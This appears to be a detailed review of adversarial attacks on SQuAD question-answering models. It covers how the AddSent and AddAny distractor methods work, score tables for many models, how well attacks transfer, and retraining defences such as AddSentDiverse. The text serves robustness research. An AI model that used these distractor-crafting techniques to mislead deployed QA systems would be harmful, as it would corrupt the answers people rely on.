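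The same problem turned up in a recent test of how language models respond to user pressure and conflicting evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) reports that 10 questions were replaced after an audit because supposedly different answer options meant the same thing, and 39 because the altered passage still contained part of the original answer, such as a surname.

Besides using synonyms, a distractor can go wrong by giving the question a second correct answer. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" does not strictly contradict a passage in which Tesla leaves for Prague that January, since a person can move twice in a year. But both cities would then be correct answers. Jia and Liang define compatibility as avoiding contradiction, but a distractor must also not answer the question, which is the standard they applied when they checked the sentences by hand.

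A language model can easily write a distractor that puts the correct answer in doubt. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) had GPT-3.5 write distractors and filtered them automatically, without a human checking each one. One question asks how committees in the Scottish Parliament compare to other systems, and the correct answer is "stronger". GPT-3.5's distractor kept most of the question's wording but likened the committees to elephants, and a small ELECTRA model answered "like elephants in the African savannah".

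The sentence is about the right committees and makes the right comparison, so it literally answers the question. A reader rejects it because it is absurd, but Marcus points out that recognizing the absurdity requires knowledge from outside the passage. Of 100 errors Marcus reviewed, 29 involved distractors that kept some of the question's nouns. These distractors are not necessarily all invalid, since many of AddSent's sentences also keep some nouns. But AddSent's rules would not have produced the elephant sentence, because the program gives up if it cannot change any word in the question.

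Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures under AddAny and found that none of the added word sequences contradicted the correct answer, which is unsurprising because the sequences are gibberish. They did not test people on AddAny, because its search needs far more responses than a human reader could give. They could have shown people the sequences that had fooled the models, but those would not have been the worst cases for people.

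How a model should respond to gibberish is also less clear. Welbl and colleagues raise this objection to a related kind of test that deletes most of the input's words. The objection is weaker against AddAny, which leaves the original passage intact, so a reader can ignore the last ten words. But the resulting passage is less like ordinary text than one with a grammatical distractor, so it meets Jia and Liang's requirement of closeness less well.

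### Later work with the released sentences

Wang and Bansal examined the remaining errors of a model they had trained to resist AddSent and found further signs of faulty distractors. In 46 cases, a third of the total, the model's wrong answer came from the distractor. They attributed these mainly to distractors with swapped names and to malformed ones "that in fact do answer the question", but did not give separate counts. A few faulty distractors make little difference to a model that scores 34 F1, but they matter more as models improve because they can account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

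Other researchers have reused Jia and Liang's distractors without rechecking them. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues filtered their automatically generated examples in several rounds, but exempted these distractors because crowdworkers had already approved them. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) labelled all 1,787 examples in the AddOneSent file by question type, but not by validity, in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*. They counted 728 examples with a distractor, fewer than the 787 expected from the file's labels.

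Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, sorted 2,089 errors that a small ELECTRA model made on AddSent. They classed 20.7% as choosing the distractor, but their categories do not separate valid distractors from invalid ones. One of their own examples is invalid because it contradicts the correct answer. The question is when the Eiffel Tower was built, the passage gives 1889, and the sentence they label as an AddSent distractor reads "The tower was constructed by Gustave Eiffel in 1887." Both dates are for the same tower, so a model could learn to reject the distractor only by preferring one date over the other, which is a different skill from noticing that a sentence is about something else.

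## How sixteen published models scored

Jia and Liang ran all sixteen models on the same 1,000 development questions, with both the original and the altered passages. They had developed the attack using only four of the models, the BiDAF and Match-LSTM systems, so the results for the other twelve show whether it also works on models they hadn't used.

### The scores

These are the F1 scores of all sixteen, in order of their scores on the original passages:

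| Model | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| SEDT (Structural Embedding of Dependency Trees), ensemble | 80.1 | 46.5 | 35.0 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 47.7 | 37.4 |
| jNet | 78.6 | 47.0 | 37.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
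| ReasoNet, single | 78.2 | 50.3 | 39.4 |
| MPCM (Multi-Perspective Context Matching), single | 77.0 | 50.0 | 40.3 |
| SEDT, single | 76.9 | 44.8 | 33.9 |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| DCR (Dynamic Chunk Reader) | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression baseline | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

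The models' average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, which uses the worst distractor sentence for each model. It fell to 46.6 under AddOneSent, which picks a sentence at random, so a random sentence accounted for about three-quarters of the AddSent drop. Human scores fell 3.4 points under AddOneSent.

The AddSent and AddOneSent averages both seem to include 213 questions that had no distractor added. If the models scored their usual average of 75.4 on those questions, they averaged about 26 under AddSent and 39 under AddOneSent on the rest.

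Under AddSent, the four development systems lost 44 points on average, while the other twelve lost 37. Some fitting of the attack to the development systems could explain the gap. But each of the twelve lost at least 27 points, and the logistic regression, which started with the lowest score, lost the least. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about 3 points either way, which is small compared with these losses but too large to rank models that are a point apart.

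A model's original score only weakly predicted its score under AddSent. The SEDT ensemble dropped from second place to tenth, while DCR rose from fifteenth to eighth. Among the fifteen neural models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.4. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found a clearer trend in a broader collection of SQuAD models, with AddSent scores rising roughly linearly with original scores. The two findings are compatible because the fifteen neural models of 2017 spanned only 12 points on the original passages, and differences in design could easily hide a general trend within that range.

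Ensembles lost most of their advantage over single models when distractors were added. Five of the models have both a single and an ensemble version, and on the original passages the ensembles scored 3.0 points higher on average. Under AddSent the advantage fell to 0.5 points, and the BiDAF and Mnemonic Reader ensembles did slightly worse than their single versions. This suggests that the members of an ensemble were mostly misled by the same sentences.

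### Adding gibberish

With AddAny and AddCommon included, the four development systems scored as follows:

| Passages | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 43.4 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
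| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 |

(The original average is the one Jia and Liang report; the rounded scores in the row give 75.6.)

AddAny could make the four models fail on almost any question. The BiDAF ensemble scored highest of the four on the original passages but lowest under AddAny. AddCommon, which uses ordinary words that match the question only by chance, lowered the models' scores by about 30 points.

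The ensembles scored much higher than the single models under AddCommon, by 12 points for Match-LSTM and 11 for BiDAF. Under AddSent, the difference was 2 points for Match-LSTM and zero for BiDAF. This is probably because strings of common words exploit quirks of individual networks, which partly cancel out in an ensemble, whereas words from the question mislead all the members. AddAny can also use question words, and both ensembles scored below 12 under it.

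### What the wrong answers looked like

To exclude errors the models would have made without the distractors, Jia and Liang looked only at questions that a model had first answered exactly right. They called a question a failure if the model got it wrong under AddSent, and a success if it stayed right. In 96.6% of failures, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. This supports the overstability explanation, because many of the wrong answers would have come from the original text if the longer passage had merely confused the models.

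Most wrong answers were about as long as correct ones, but BiDAF sometimes returned very long spans. The longest correct answer in the development set has 29 words. The single BiDAF model exceeded that length in 5.0% of its failures and the ensemble in 1.6%. BiDAF chooses the start and end of an answer independently, so it can place the start in the original text and the end in the distractor, and the answer then includes everything in between. Match-LSTM avoids such answers by limiting span length.

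The same kind of error can occur without a distractor. In an example from *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020), BERT has to name the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The passage mentions "little boy" and, a sentence later, "fat man", the Nagasaki bomb. BERT's top answer, at 33.3%, ran from the first name through the second, just ahead of "little boy" alone at 32.15%. When Fajcik and colleagues trained BERT to score whole spans instead, its F1 on AddSent rose only from 52.6 to 53.5, so predicting starts and ends independently cannot be a main cause of the failures.

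Jia and Liang also sorted 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by how the distractor differed from the question:

| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| A different name | 75 |
| An antonym of a question word | 33 |
| A different number or date | 17 |
| Another change by a crowdworker | 7 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because a sentence can contain several changes. Changed names are the most common, possibly because the program changed names most often. Without a matching count for the questions the model got right, it is unclear whether changed names fool the model more than antonyms do.

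Some of the crowdworkers' changes produced unconvincing distractors. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". This sentence names no method, yet the model answered "corruption", a word already in the question.

### Why some answers survived

Models did better when the passage repeated a phrase from the question word for word. Among the questions where the BiDAF ensemble succeeded, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% where it failed. The odds of success against AddSent were about 2.7 times as high when a question had such a match. Jia and Liang found the same tendency in all four systems and for every run length they tried, from two words to seven.

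The Huguenot question shows how a model can fail when the passage doesn't closely match the question's wording. The question has "the number of new Huguenot colonists declined", but the passage has only "thereafter, the numbers declined", so the distractor about Acadian colonists is a much closer match. A model that looks for the best match would choose the distractor's year, as the BiDAF ensemble did. If the passage had copied a long phrase from the question, the real evidence would have been the closer match, because AddSent always changes something in the question when it creates a distractor.

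Distractors also fooled models less often on short questions. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble got right under AddSent, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Jia and Liang attribute this to AddSent changing at least one word of every question it uses. One change leaves most of a long question's wording intact, so the distractor still looks relevant, but it may remove most of the words that the distractor shared with a short question.

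The models may also have succeeded on some short questions only because nothing was added to their passages. A short question gives the program fewer words to change, so the program is probably more likely to produce no distractor for it, and a question that never received a distractor also counts as a success. Questions without distractors could account for about half of the ensemble's AddSent score (213 questions at its usual 80 F1 would contribute 17 of the 34.2 points). Length does not explain the finding about phrases, however. A short question has fewer four-word runs that could match, so a surplus of short questions among the successes should have made matches rarer there.

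Mnemonic Reader did best. Its single version scored 46.6 under AddSent, about 6 points above the best of the other models, although its original score was unremarkable. Jia and Liang suggest that its "self-alignment layer" helped. The layer compares the passage with itself and so connects words that are far apart. This might help the model gather all the evidence for the correct answer and become more confident in it than in the fake one. Jia and Liang did not test this hypothesis directly by removing the layer, retraining the model and checking whether the advantage disappeared.

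### Whether distractors carry over to other models

In computer vision, an image altered to fool one model often fools others as well. To see whether this also holds for text, Jia and Liang took the passages that AddSent and AddAny had produced against each development system and ran the other three on them. Each row below gives the system that the attack targeted, and each column the system that then read the passages:

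| Target and attack | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM single, AddSent | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble, AddSent | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| BiDAF single, AddSent | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble, AddSent | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| Match-LSTM single, AddAny | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
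| Match-LSTM ensemble, AddAny | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| BiDAF single, AddAny | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble, AddAny | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

Passages that AddSent chose against one system lowered other systems' scores nearly as much. Systems averaged 31.3 on passages chosen against them and 36.1 on passages chosen against another system, so about 89% of the drop carried over. Each of the twelve transfer scores was also lower than the same system's score under AddOneSent, so a wording that fools one model is more likely than a random one to fool another.

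With AddAny, the average score rose from 6.7 on passages made for the system being tested to 51.0 on passages made for another system. Only about 36% of the drop carried over, but 25 points is still a considerable loss from gibberish made for a different system.

The contrast probably comes from how the two methods choose their text. AddSent picks from a few candidates that all resemble the question. That resemblance misleads every model, so using the target model's answers affects only which wording is chosen. AddAny's long search can exploit details specific to one model. It also stops at the first success, so it may settle on a sequence that barely fools its target and easily fails on another model.

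Sequences made for an ensemble transferred better than those made for a single model. The single BiDAF model scored 25.0 on AddAny passages made for the BiDAF ensemble, while the ensemble scored 46.4 on passages made for the single model. This may be because a sequence has to work on many of an ensemble's members to fool the ensemble.

### Two ways to score the released file

Jia and Liang published their data and a script for running AddSent on any SQuAD system. The AddSent file has 3,560 items but appears to cover only 1,000 questions, so there are two ways to combine a model's answers into one score, and the results can differ widely.

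All the AddSent scores above use worst-case scoring, in which each question gets the model's lowest score across its altered passages. Wang and Bansal scored their own AddSent variants the same way. The alternative is to average over all 3,560 items in the file, including the unaltered originals, as with an ordinary test set.

Suppose that a model reads the four versions of the Tesla passage and falls for one of them:

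| Added sentence | Model's answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prague | 100 |
| Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. | Chicago | 0 |
| Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. | Prague | 100 |
| In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago. | Prague | 100 |

Worst-case scoring gives this question 0, while the average over the four items is 75. If all three distractors had fooled the model, the average would still be 25, because the original passage is one of the four items.

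The gap can be nearly as large over the whole file. A model could answer every original correctly and fail on exactly one altered version of each of the 787 questions that have any. Its worst-case score would be 21.3, from the 213 questions without a distractor, but its average over all items would be 77.9 (2,773/3,560). The AddOneSent file has the same problem, even with at most one altered version per question. A model that answered every original correctly and failed on every altered version would score 21.3 if each question counted once, but 56.0 as an average over the file's 1,787 items.

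These calculations depend on the file's make-up, which later counts help to confirm. In *Improving Question Answering Performance Using Knowledge Distillation and Active Learning*, Boreshban, Mirbostani and colleagues (2021) count 3,560 questions in 3,358 paragraphs for AddSent, and 1,787 questions in 1,585 paragraphs for AddOneSent. Both files have 202 more questions than paragraphs, as expected if they contain the same originals, since several original questions can share a paragraph but each altered paragraph belongs to one question. A set of 1,000 originals would then have 798 paragraphs. This fits a random draw of 1,000 development questions, which should cover about 820 paragraphs if the questions were spread evenly over them, and somewhat fewer if they were not.

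The other detail is that all twenty exact-match scores Boreshban and colleagues report on the two altered test sets are whole multiples of 0.1, such as 48.20 and 63.10, while their scores on ordinary SQuAD include figures like 86.91. Exact match is a share of questions, so this pattern suggests a total of exactly 1,000 questions, each scored once. Chen and Tanrikulu's count conflicts with this, because their 728 altered examples in the AddOneSent file would leave 1,059 unaltered ones, more than Jia and Liang sampled.

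Later papers have scored models by different rules. Fajcik and colleagues list 3,560 examples but score the worst answer for each question, and their figure for the base version of BERT, 52.6 F1, is close to Boreshban and colleagues' 53.8. In *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020), Chen and Durrett report only 39.2 for the same version of BERT. They left out the unaltered originals, which raise the scores in the other papers, and kept only questions with a word like "who" or "what".

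Other scores seem to be averages over all items, both original and altered. *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (2026) reports that a small ELECTRA model had an exact match of 78.1 on ordinary SQuAD, 52.8 on AddSent and 62.5 on AddOneSent. If the last two scores are such averages and the model scored 78.1 on the original items, its exact match on the altered items alone was 42.9 for AddSent and 42.7 for AddOneSent. These two should be about equal, because AddOneSent draws its sentences at random from AddSent's. The same calculation on Boreshban and colleagues' scores for BERT gives 35.4 and 28.8, which do not match.

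If that reading is right, the ELECTRA model's reported 69.1 F1 on AddOneSent would be about 56 with each question counted once. Comparing the uncorrected score with the 2017 scores would then overstate the progress since 2017 by about 13 points.

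## Retraining on distractors, and moving the distractor

Jia and Liang tried to make the single version of BiDAF more resistant to distractors by including some in its training data. Paying crowdworkers to edit a sentence for each of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions would have cost too much, so they ran only the automatic steps of AddSent and kept the unedited sentences, despite their clumsy word order. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original passages and the altered copies, and a control model on the original passages alone.

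Retraining doubled F1 on AddSent, from 34.8 to 70.4, and barely changed the score on ordinary passages. Jia and Liang then built a variant, AddSentMod, which differs from AddSent in two superficial ways. It puts the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end, and it uses different fake answers, so that a question about a person gets "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

| BiDAF's training data | F1 on original passages | F1 on AddSent | F1 on AddSentMod |
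|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages only | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Original and altered passages | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

The control model scored about the same on both altered tests, so AddSentMod is not a harder test in itself. Retraining raised the score by 35.6 points on AddSent but by only 4.9 on AddSentMod, where the distractor had moved and its fake answer had changed. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers that AddSent usually proposes.

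Both shortcuts come from the way the training data was made. The distractor was always the last sentence of an altered passage and never contained the correct answer. The fake answers came from a short fixed list, so words like "Chicago" repeatedly appeared as wrong answers. A model could do well on these passages with either shortcut, without comparing the distractor's meaning to the question. The rules it learned were probably less crude. Some SQuAD answers are in the last sentence, so a model that always ignored it would have lost more than 0.7 points on the original passages. Perhaps it discounted the last sentence only when that sentence also resembled the question or contained a familiar fake answer.

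### AddSentDiverse

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and its fake answer, so its results cannot show which shortcut mattered more. Wang and Bansal separated the two shortcuts and tried to remove both from the training data. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage. To choose a fake answer, it sorts all the answers in SQuAD's training set by type and picks one at random from the same type as the correct answer. If the correct answer is a place, the fake one might be any other place that answers a training question, rather than always "Chicago" as in AddSent.

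They tested this on a stronger model than the original BiDAF. It added a self-attention layer and ELMo, a set of pretrained word vectors that change with context, and in January 2018 it was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard. Altered passages made up 20% of the training data. Besides AddSent and AddSentMod, there were two new test sets: AddSentPrepend moves AddSent's distractor to the start and changes nothing else, and AddSentRandom puts it at a random point. Wang and Bansal scored each question by its worst version, as in 2017. These are the F1 scores:

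| Training data | Original | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 | 50.20 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 | 64.23 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 | 78.19 |

Without retraining, the model scored between 40 and 43 wherever the distractor was. Its original weakness therefore had little to do with position, and retraining caused the sensitivity to position in the second row.

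The second row also gives a rough estimate of how much each of the two shortcuts contributed. Moving the same sentences from the end to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. By this count, position accounts for 84% of the fall, but that probably understates the role of the fake answers. With the distractor at the start, the model was already within about 10 points of the model without retraining, so its score had little room to fall further. A test with new fake answers at the end of the passage would have isolated their effect, but the table doesn't include one.

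Wang and Bansal consider AddSentRandom the better test of whether a model can recognize a distractor by its meaning, because the model can't identify a randomly placed distractor by its position. The AddSent-trained model scored 59.03 on it, and in 77.0% of the remaining errors it chose words from the distractor.

Training on AddSentDiverse raised scores on the three tests with moved distractors by about 24 points on average. It lowered scores by only 2.6 points on AddSent, compared with the AddSent-trained model, and 1.2 points on ordinary passages, compared with the model trained without distractors. The loss on AddSent is not a concern, since some of the AddSent-trained model's higher score presumably came from the distractor's predictable position.

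All four altered tests still use sentences first generated by the same rules. Randomising the position and the fake answer doesn't hide the phrasing of a question that a program has turned into a statement, and a model could learn to recognise that phrasing too.

### Where the distractor stands in training

To study position more closely, Wang and Bansal trained the model on four sets that differ only in where the distractor goes, and tested each version with the distractor last and first:

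| Position in training | Distractor last in test | Distractor first in test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 | 70.02 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 | 65.75 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 | 74.54 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 | 76.85 |

Models trained with the distractor always at one end of the passage did best when it appeared at that end and much worse when it appeared at the other. A model trained with the distractor in the middle did about equally well at both ends, but slightly worse at each than a model trained with random placement.

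(The four sets are supposed to use AddSentDiverse's varied fake answers, but the "last" row is almost identical to that of the AddSent-trained model, whose fake answers were fixed. The experiment may have used fixed fake answers throughout. The comparison between positions holds either way, as long as all four sets used the same kind.)

In an appendix, Wang and Bansal offer a way to predict such results. They assume that a model learns how often the distractor appears at each position, counting both from the front of the passage and from the back. If X is the distractor's position from the front, Y its position from the back, and n the number of sentences with the distractor included, the score for sentence number a is

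score(a) = P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a)

The probabilities come from the training data, and a high score means that a sentence's location is a reason to suspect it. X counts sentences from the front, starting at 1, and Y counts them from the back, starting at 0, so Y = n − X in a paragraph of n sentences. If Y also started at 1, the formula would mark the wrong sentence as suspect.

Take a test passage of five sentences, and suppose for simplicity that a third of the training passages have three sentences, a third have five and a third have seven, all including the distractor. If the distractor was always last in training, Y was always 0. The score of the fifth sentence is then

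P(X = 5) + P(Y = 0) = 1/3 + 1 ≈ 1.33

The 1/3 comes from the five-sentence training passages, where the last sentence is also the fifth. The third sentence gets P(X = 3) + P(Y = 2) = 1/3 + 0, because the distractor was third in the three-sentence passages. The other sentences get zero. The same calculation for other placements gives:

| Position in training | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 | Sum |
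|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.81 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Sixth, or last if shorter | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

Wang and Bansal call the score a probability, but it is the sum of two probabilities. It can exceed 1 for a single sentence, and the scores for a passage do not add up to 1, so they are meaningful only for comparing sentences. Random placement gives the sentences nearly equal scores, as it also did with SQuAD's real passage lengths, so it gives the model little basis for treating any one sentence as the distractor.

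They tested the idea on two new training sets, with the distractor inserted as the third or the sixth sentence. For the third position, they predicted that the model would do slightly better with the distractor last than first. (In the table the two ends tie, but in a three-sentence passage the third sentence is the last one.) For the sixth, they predicted a much larger advantage for the last position, since in most SQuAD passages a sixth sentence would be at or near the end. Both predictions were correct:

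| Position in training | Distractor last in test | Distractor first in test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 75.47 | 72.79 | 2.7 |
| Sixth | 77.73 | 64.42 | 13.3 |

Two correct predictions about which gap is larger are modest support for the score, and it doesn't explain one result in the main experiment. The rows for "first" and "last" in the worked table are mirror images for any mix of passage lengths, so the two models should lose about the same amount when the distractor moves to the other end. But the model trained with the distractor first lost 19.6 points, and the one trained with it last lost 27.6.

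A possible reason is that the score is based only on where the distractors are, not on where the answers are. According to *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers, or 32%, are in the first sentence of the passage. Ordinary questions still made up 80% of the training data, so a model that learned to ignore first sentences would have done worse on about a third of them. Ignoring last sentences would have hurt it on fewer questions, because the remaining two-thirds of the answers are spread over all the later sentences. The model trained with the distractor first may therefore have had to rely more on what the sentence said, which would help it when the distractor moved. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

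Ko and colleagues also showed how readily models learn from position without distractors. They trained three models only on the questions whose answers are in the first sentence, then tested them on the whole development set. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large random sample. The third model, XLNet, is a 2019 pretrained language model that represents word positions relative to one another.

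| Model | F1, random sample | F1, first-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.52 | 27.92 |
| BERT | 85.06 | 37.48 |
| XLNet | 88.32 | 45.27 |

The biased BERT still scored 85.81 on questions with the answer in the first sentence, but only 12.12 on all the others. Shuffling the sentences of each training passage brought its overall score back to 81.90. This resembles AddSentDiverse's random placement of the distractor, since both break the link between a sentence's position and its role. Ko and colleagues do not recommend shuffling as a general fix, because a model cannot learn to reason across sentences from scrambled text.

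They preferred to supply the position information separately during training. A fixed component gave the probability that the answer was in each sentence, and a learned weight set how strongly this was combined with the model's own output. Learning the position pattern itself was then less useful to the model, and the fixed component was removed at test time. With this method, BERT recovered to 81.64. On the full SQuAD training set, the method made almost no difference (88.44, against 88.63 without it), which suggests that ordinary SQuAD training does not produce a strong position bias. This agrees with the scores of the model without retraining, which were much the same wherever the distractor was placed.

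### Fake answers and word relations

For the effect of the fake answers alone, the best evidence is a comparison between two models trained with fixed and with varied fake answers. Wang and Bansal tested both with the distractor at the start, once with AddSent's usual fake answers and once with the new ones in AddSentMod:

| Fake answers in training | Usual fake answers (AddSentPrepend) | New fake answers (AddSentMod) |
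|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 77.37 | 73.65 |
| Varied | 77.45 | 77.06 |

New fake answers lowered the score by 3.7 points when the model had trained on fixed fake answers, but by only 0.4 when it had trained on varied ones. So recognizing the fake answers is a real shortcut, but a small one compared with using the distractor's position, at least for this model. Once position was no longer a clue, the model trained on fixed fake answers evidently learned something that worked on unfamiliar ones most of the time.

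After training on AddSentDiverse, the model still scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary passages. Wang and Bansal attributed part of this gap to the word vectors. "Domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar contexts and so get similar vectors, although swapping one for the other reverses the meaning. They therefore gave each word in the question and the passage two extra flags, one for whether the other text contains a WordNet synonym of the word and one for whether it contains an antonym.

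| Model and training data | Original | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| No flags, SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| No flags, with AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| Flags, SQuAD only | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Flags, with AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

The last row is 36.5 points above the first on AddSent, and nearly all of that comes from the retraining. Wang and Bansal claim that the flags improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training, because ordinary SQuAD has too few examples that would teach a model to use them. Their AddSent scores don't support this, since the flags added 2.2 points without the retraining and 2.0 with it. The combination did restore a point of accuracy on the original passages that the retrained model without flags had lost.

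The flags could also introduce a new shortcut. AddSent takes many of its word changes from WordNet's antonyms, so flagging WordNet antonyms comes close to marking the attack's own edits. The flags might help less against distractors from another source, but the comparison covers only AddSent.

Distractors were no longer the final model's main problem. Wang and Bansal found that 88 of its remaining errors (63.7%) were on questions it had also got wrong without any distractor. In 46 errors, it chose words from the distractor. Many of those 46 involved swapped names, which the flags do not address.

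### Distractors of other kinds

Training on AddSentDiverse protects models against AddSent-style sentences anywhere in the passage. *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that models trained this way are still vulnerable to other kinds of added text. One of the paper's tests copies the sentence that contains the answer, deletes the answer, and adds the rest to the end of the passage. One question asks which element of combustion had no role in phlogiston theory, an old account of burning, and the correct answer is "Air". When the answer sentence was added again without "Air", BERT answered "buoyancy", a word from just before the added text.

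As the possible kinds of distractor are endless, Liu and colleagues wanted a method that would not depend on anyone listing them. Their procedure uses the model's own weaknesses:

1. Insert a row of artificial word vectors into a passage.
2. Adjust these vectors, using the model's gradients, until the model either prefers an answer inside the inserted text or loses confidence in the correct one.
3. Replace each artificial vector with the closest real word, which gives a misleading but usually meaningless text.
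4. Add these passages to the training data, retrain the model, and start again with the retrained model.

In image recognition, adversarial training commonly generates new examples against the current model at every step. Jia and Liang had considered this infeasible for text because the available searches were too slow. Using gradients avoids some of that difficulty. With ERNIE 2.0, a pretrained language model from Baidu, the method raised F1 by an average of 8.4 points over five altered test sets, including AddSent and AddAny. Also training on AddSentDiverse raised the average by another 2.3 points across the models tested, so the two kinds of training data were not entirely redundant.

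In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, Maharana and Bansal (2020) retrained RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on AddSentDiverse and then tested it on alterations it had not seen. They used SQuAD 2.0, so the model could also reply that a question had no answer.

| Alteration in the test | Before retraining | After retraining on AddSentDiverse |
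|---|---|---|
| Two distractors at random positions | 45.31 | 76.52 |
| Answer sentence reworded with synonyms | 71.97 | 77.28 |
| Question paraphrased | 43.67 | 45.23 |
| Answer sentence removed, one distractor inserted | 77.75 | 70.91 |

The skill carried over well to two distractors but hardly at all to paraphrased questions, which require a different skill. The last row is more troubling. When the real evidence was removed, the retrained model was less likely than before to give the correct response, that the question has no answer. It may have learned to pick the better of two competing sentences more than to reject a sentence that does not answer the question. AddSent always includes the real evidence, so it does not test the two skills separately.

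Training on a broader mixture of alterations fixed that weakness, raising the score in the last row to 91.41, but it lowered F1 on unaltered SQuAD 2.0 from 81.17 to 78.83. Maharana and Bansal recovered the loss by using a search procedure to choose how often to apply each alteration, optimizing for the score on ordinary questions. The best mixtures reached 81.6 to 81.7. Their altered tests are also less reliable than AddSent. In a check of 96 examples, a human reader answered 85.6% correctly.

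### Four distractors in every passage

The success with two distractors depended on varied training data. In a 2024 study, Marcus found the opposite when the training distractors were always in the same place. GPT-3.5 wrote five distractors for each SQuAD question, following a few handmade examples. Marcus dropped any question for which GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong number of sentences or included the correct answer, which left 64,280 training questions. Marcus then trained a small ELECTRA model in turn on passages with zero to five of these distractors at the end, and tested it on passages with up to five at the beginning or end.

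Trained without distractors, the model scored 83.9 F1 on ordinary passages and 29.3 with one distractor at the end. Training with one distractor raised the second score to 84.2. But this model scored only 34.4 when the test passage had two distractors at the end, and 24.1 when it had one at the start. On every test with distractors at the start, it did worse than the model trained without them. In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, retraining with the distractor in a fixed position still helped somewhat when the distractor moved. Those experiments kept ordinary passages in the training data, whereas here every training passage seems to have ended in a distractor, which would make position an even more reliable way to identify the distractor.

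Models trained with four or five distractors per passage did much better. They scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end of the passage, and above 70 with two to five at the start, although they had never seen one there in training. They did badly only with a single distractor at the start, where both scored below 40. Marcus concludes that training with enough distractors per example can make a model robust, but is unsure why the models still fail in this one case.

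There is a simple explanation that would fit all these results. GPT-3.5's sentences for one question tend to be near copies of each other. Marcus's model examples for a question about Siouan-speaking tribes are "The Iroquoian-speaking tribes are Cherokee" and "The Nahuatl-speaking tribes are Aztec". A model that reads four such sentences in every training passage could learn that sentences with look-alikes are not to be trusted, and also that the end of the passage is not to be trusted. Either cue would be enough in every test but one:

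| Distractors in the test | At the end | Has look-alikes | F1, trained on four or five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at the end | Yes | No | Above 75 |
| Two to five at the end | Yes | Yes | Above 75 |
| Two to five at the start | No | Yes | Above 70 |
| One at the start | No | No | Below 40 |

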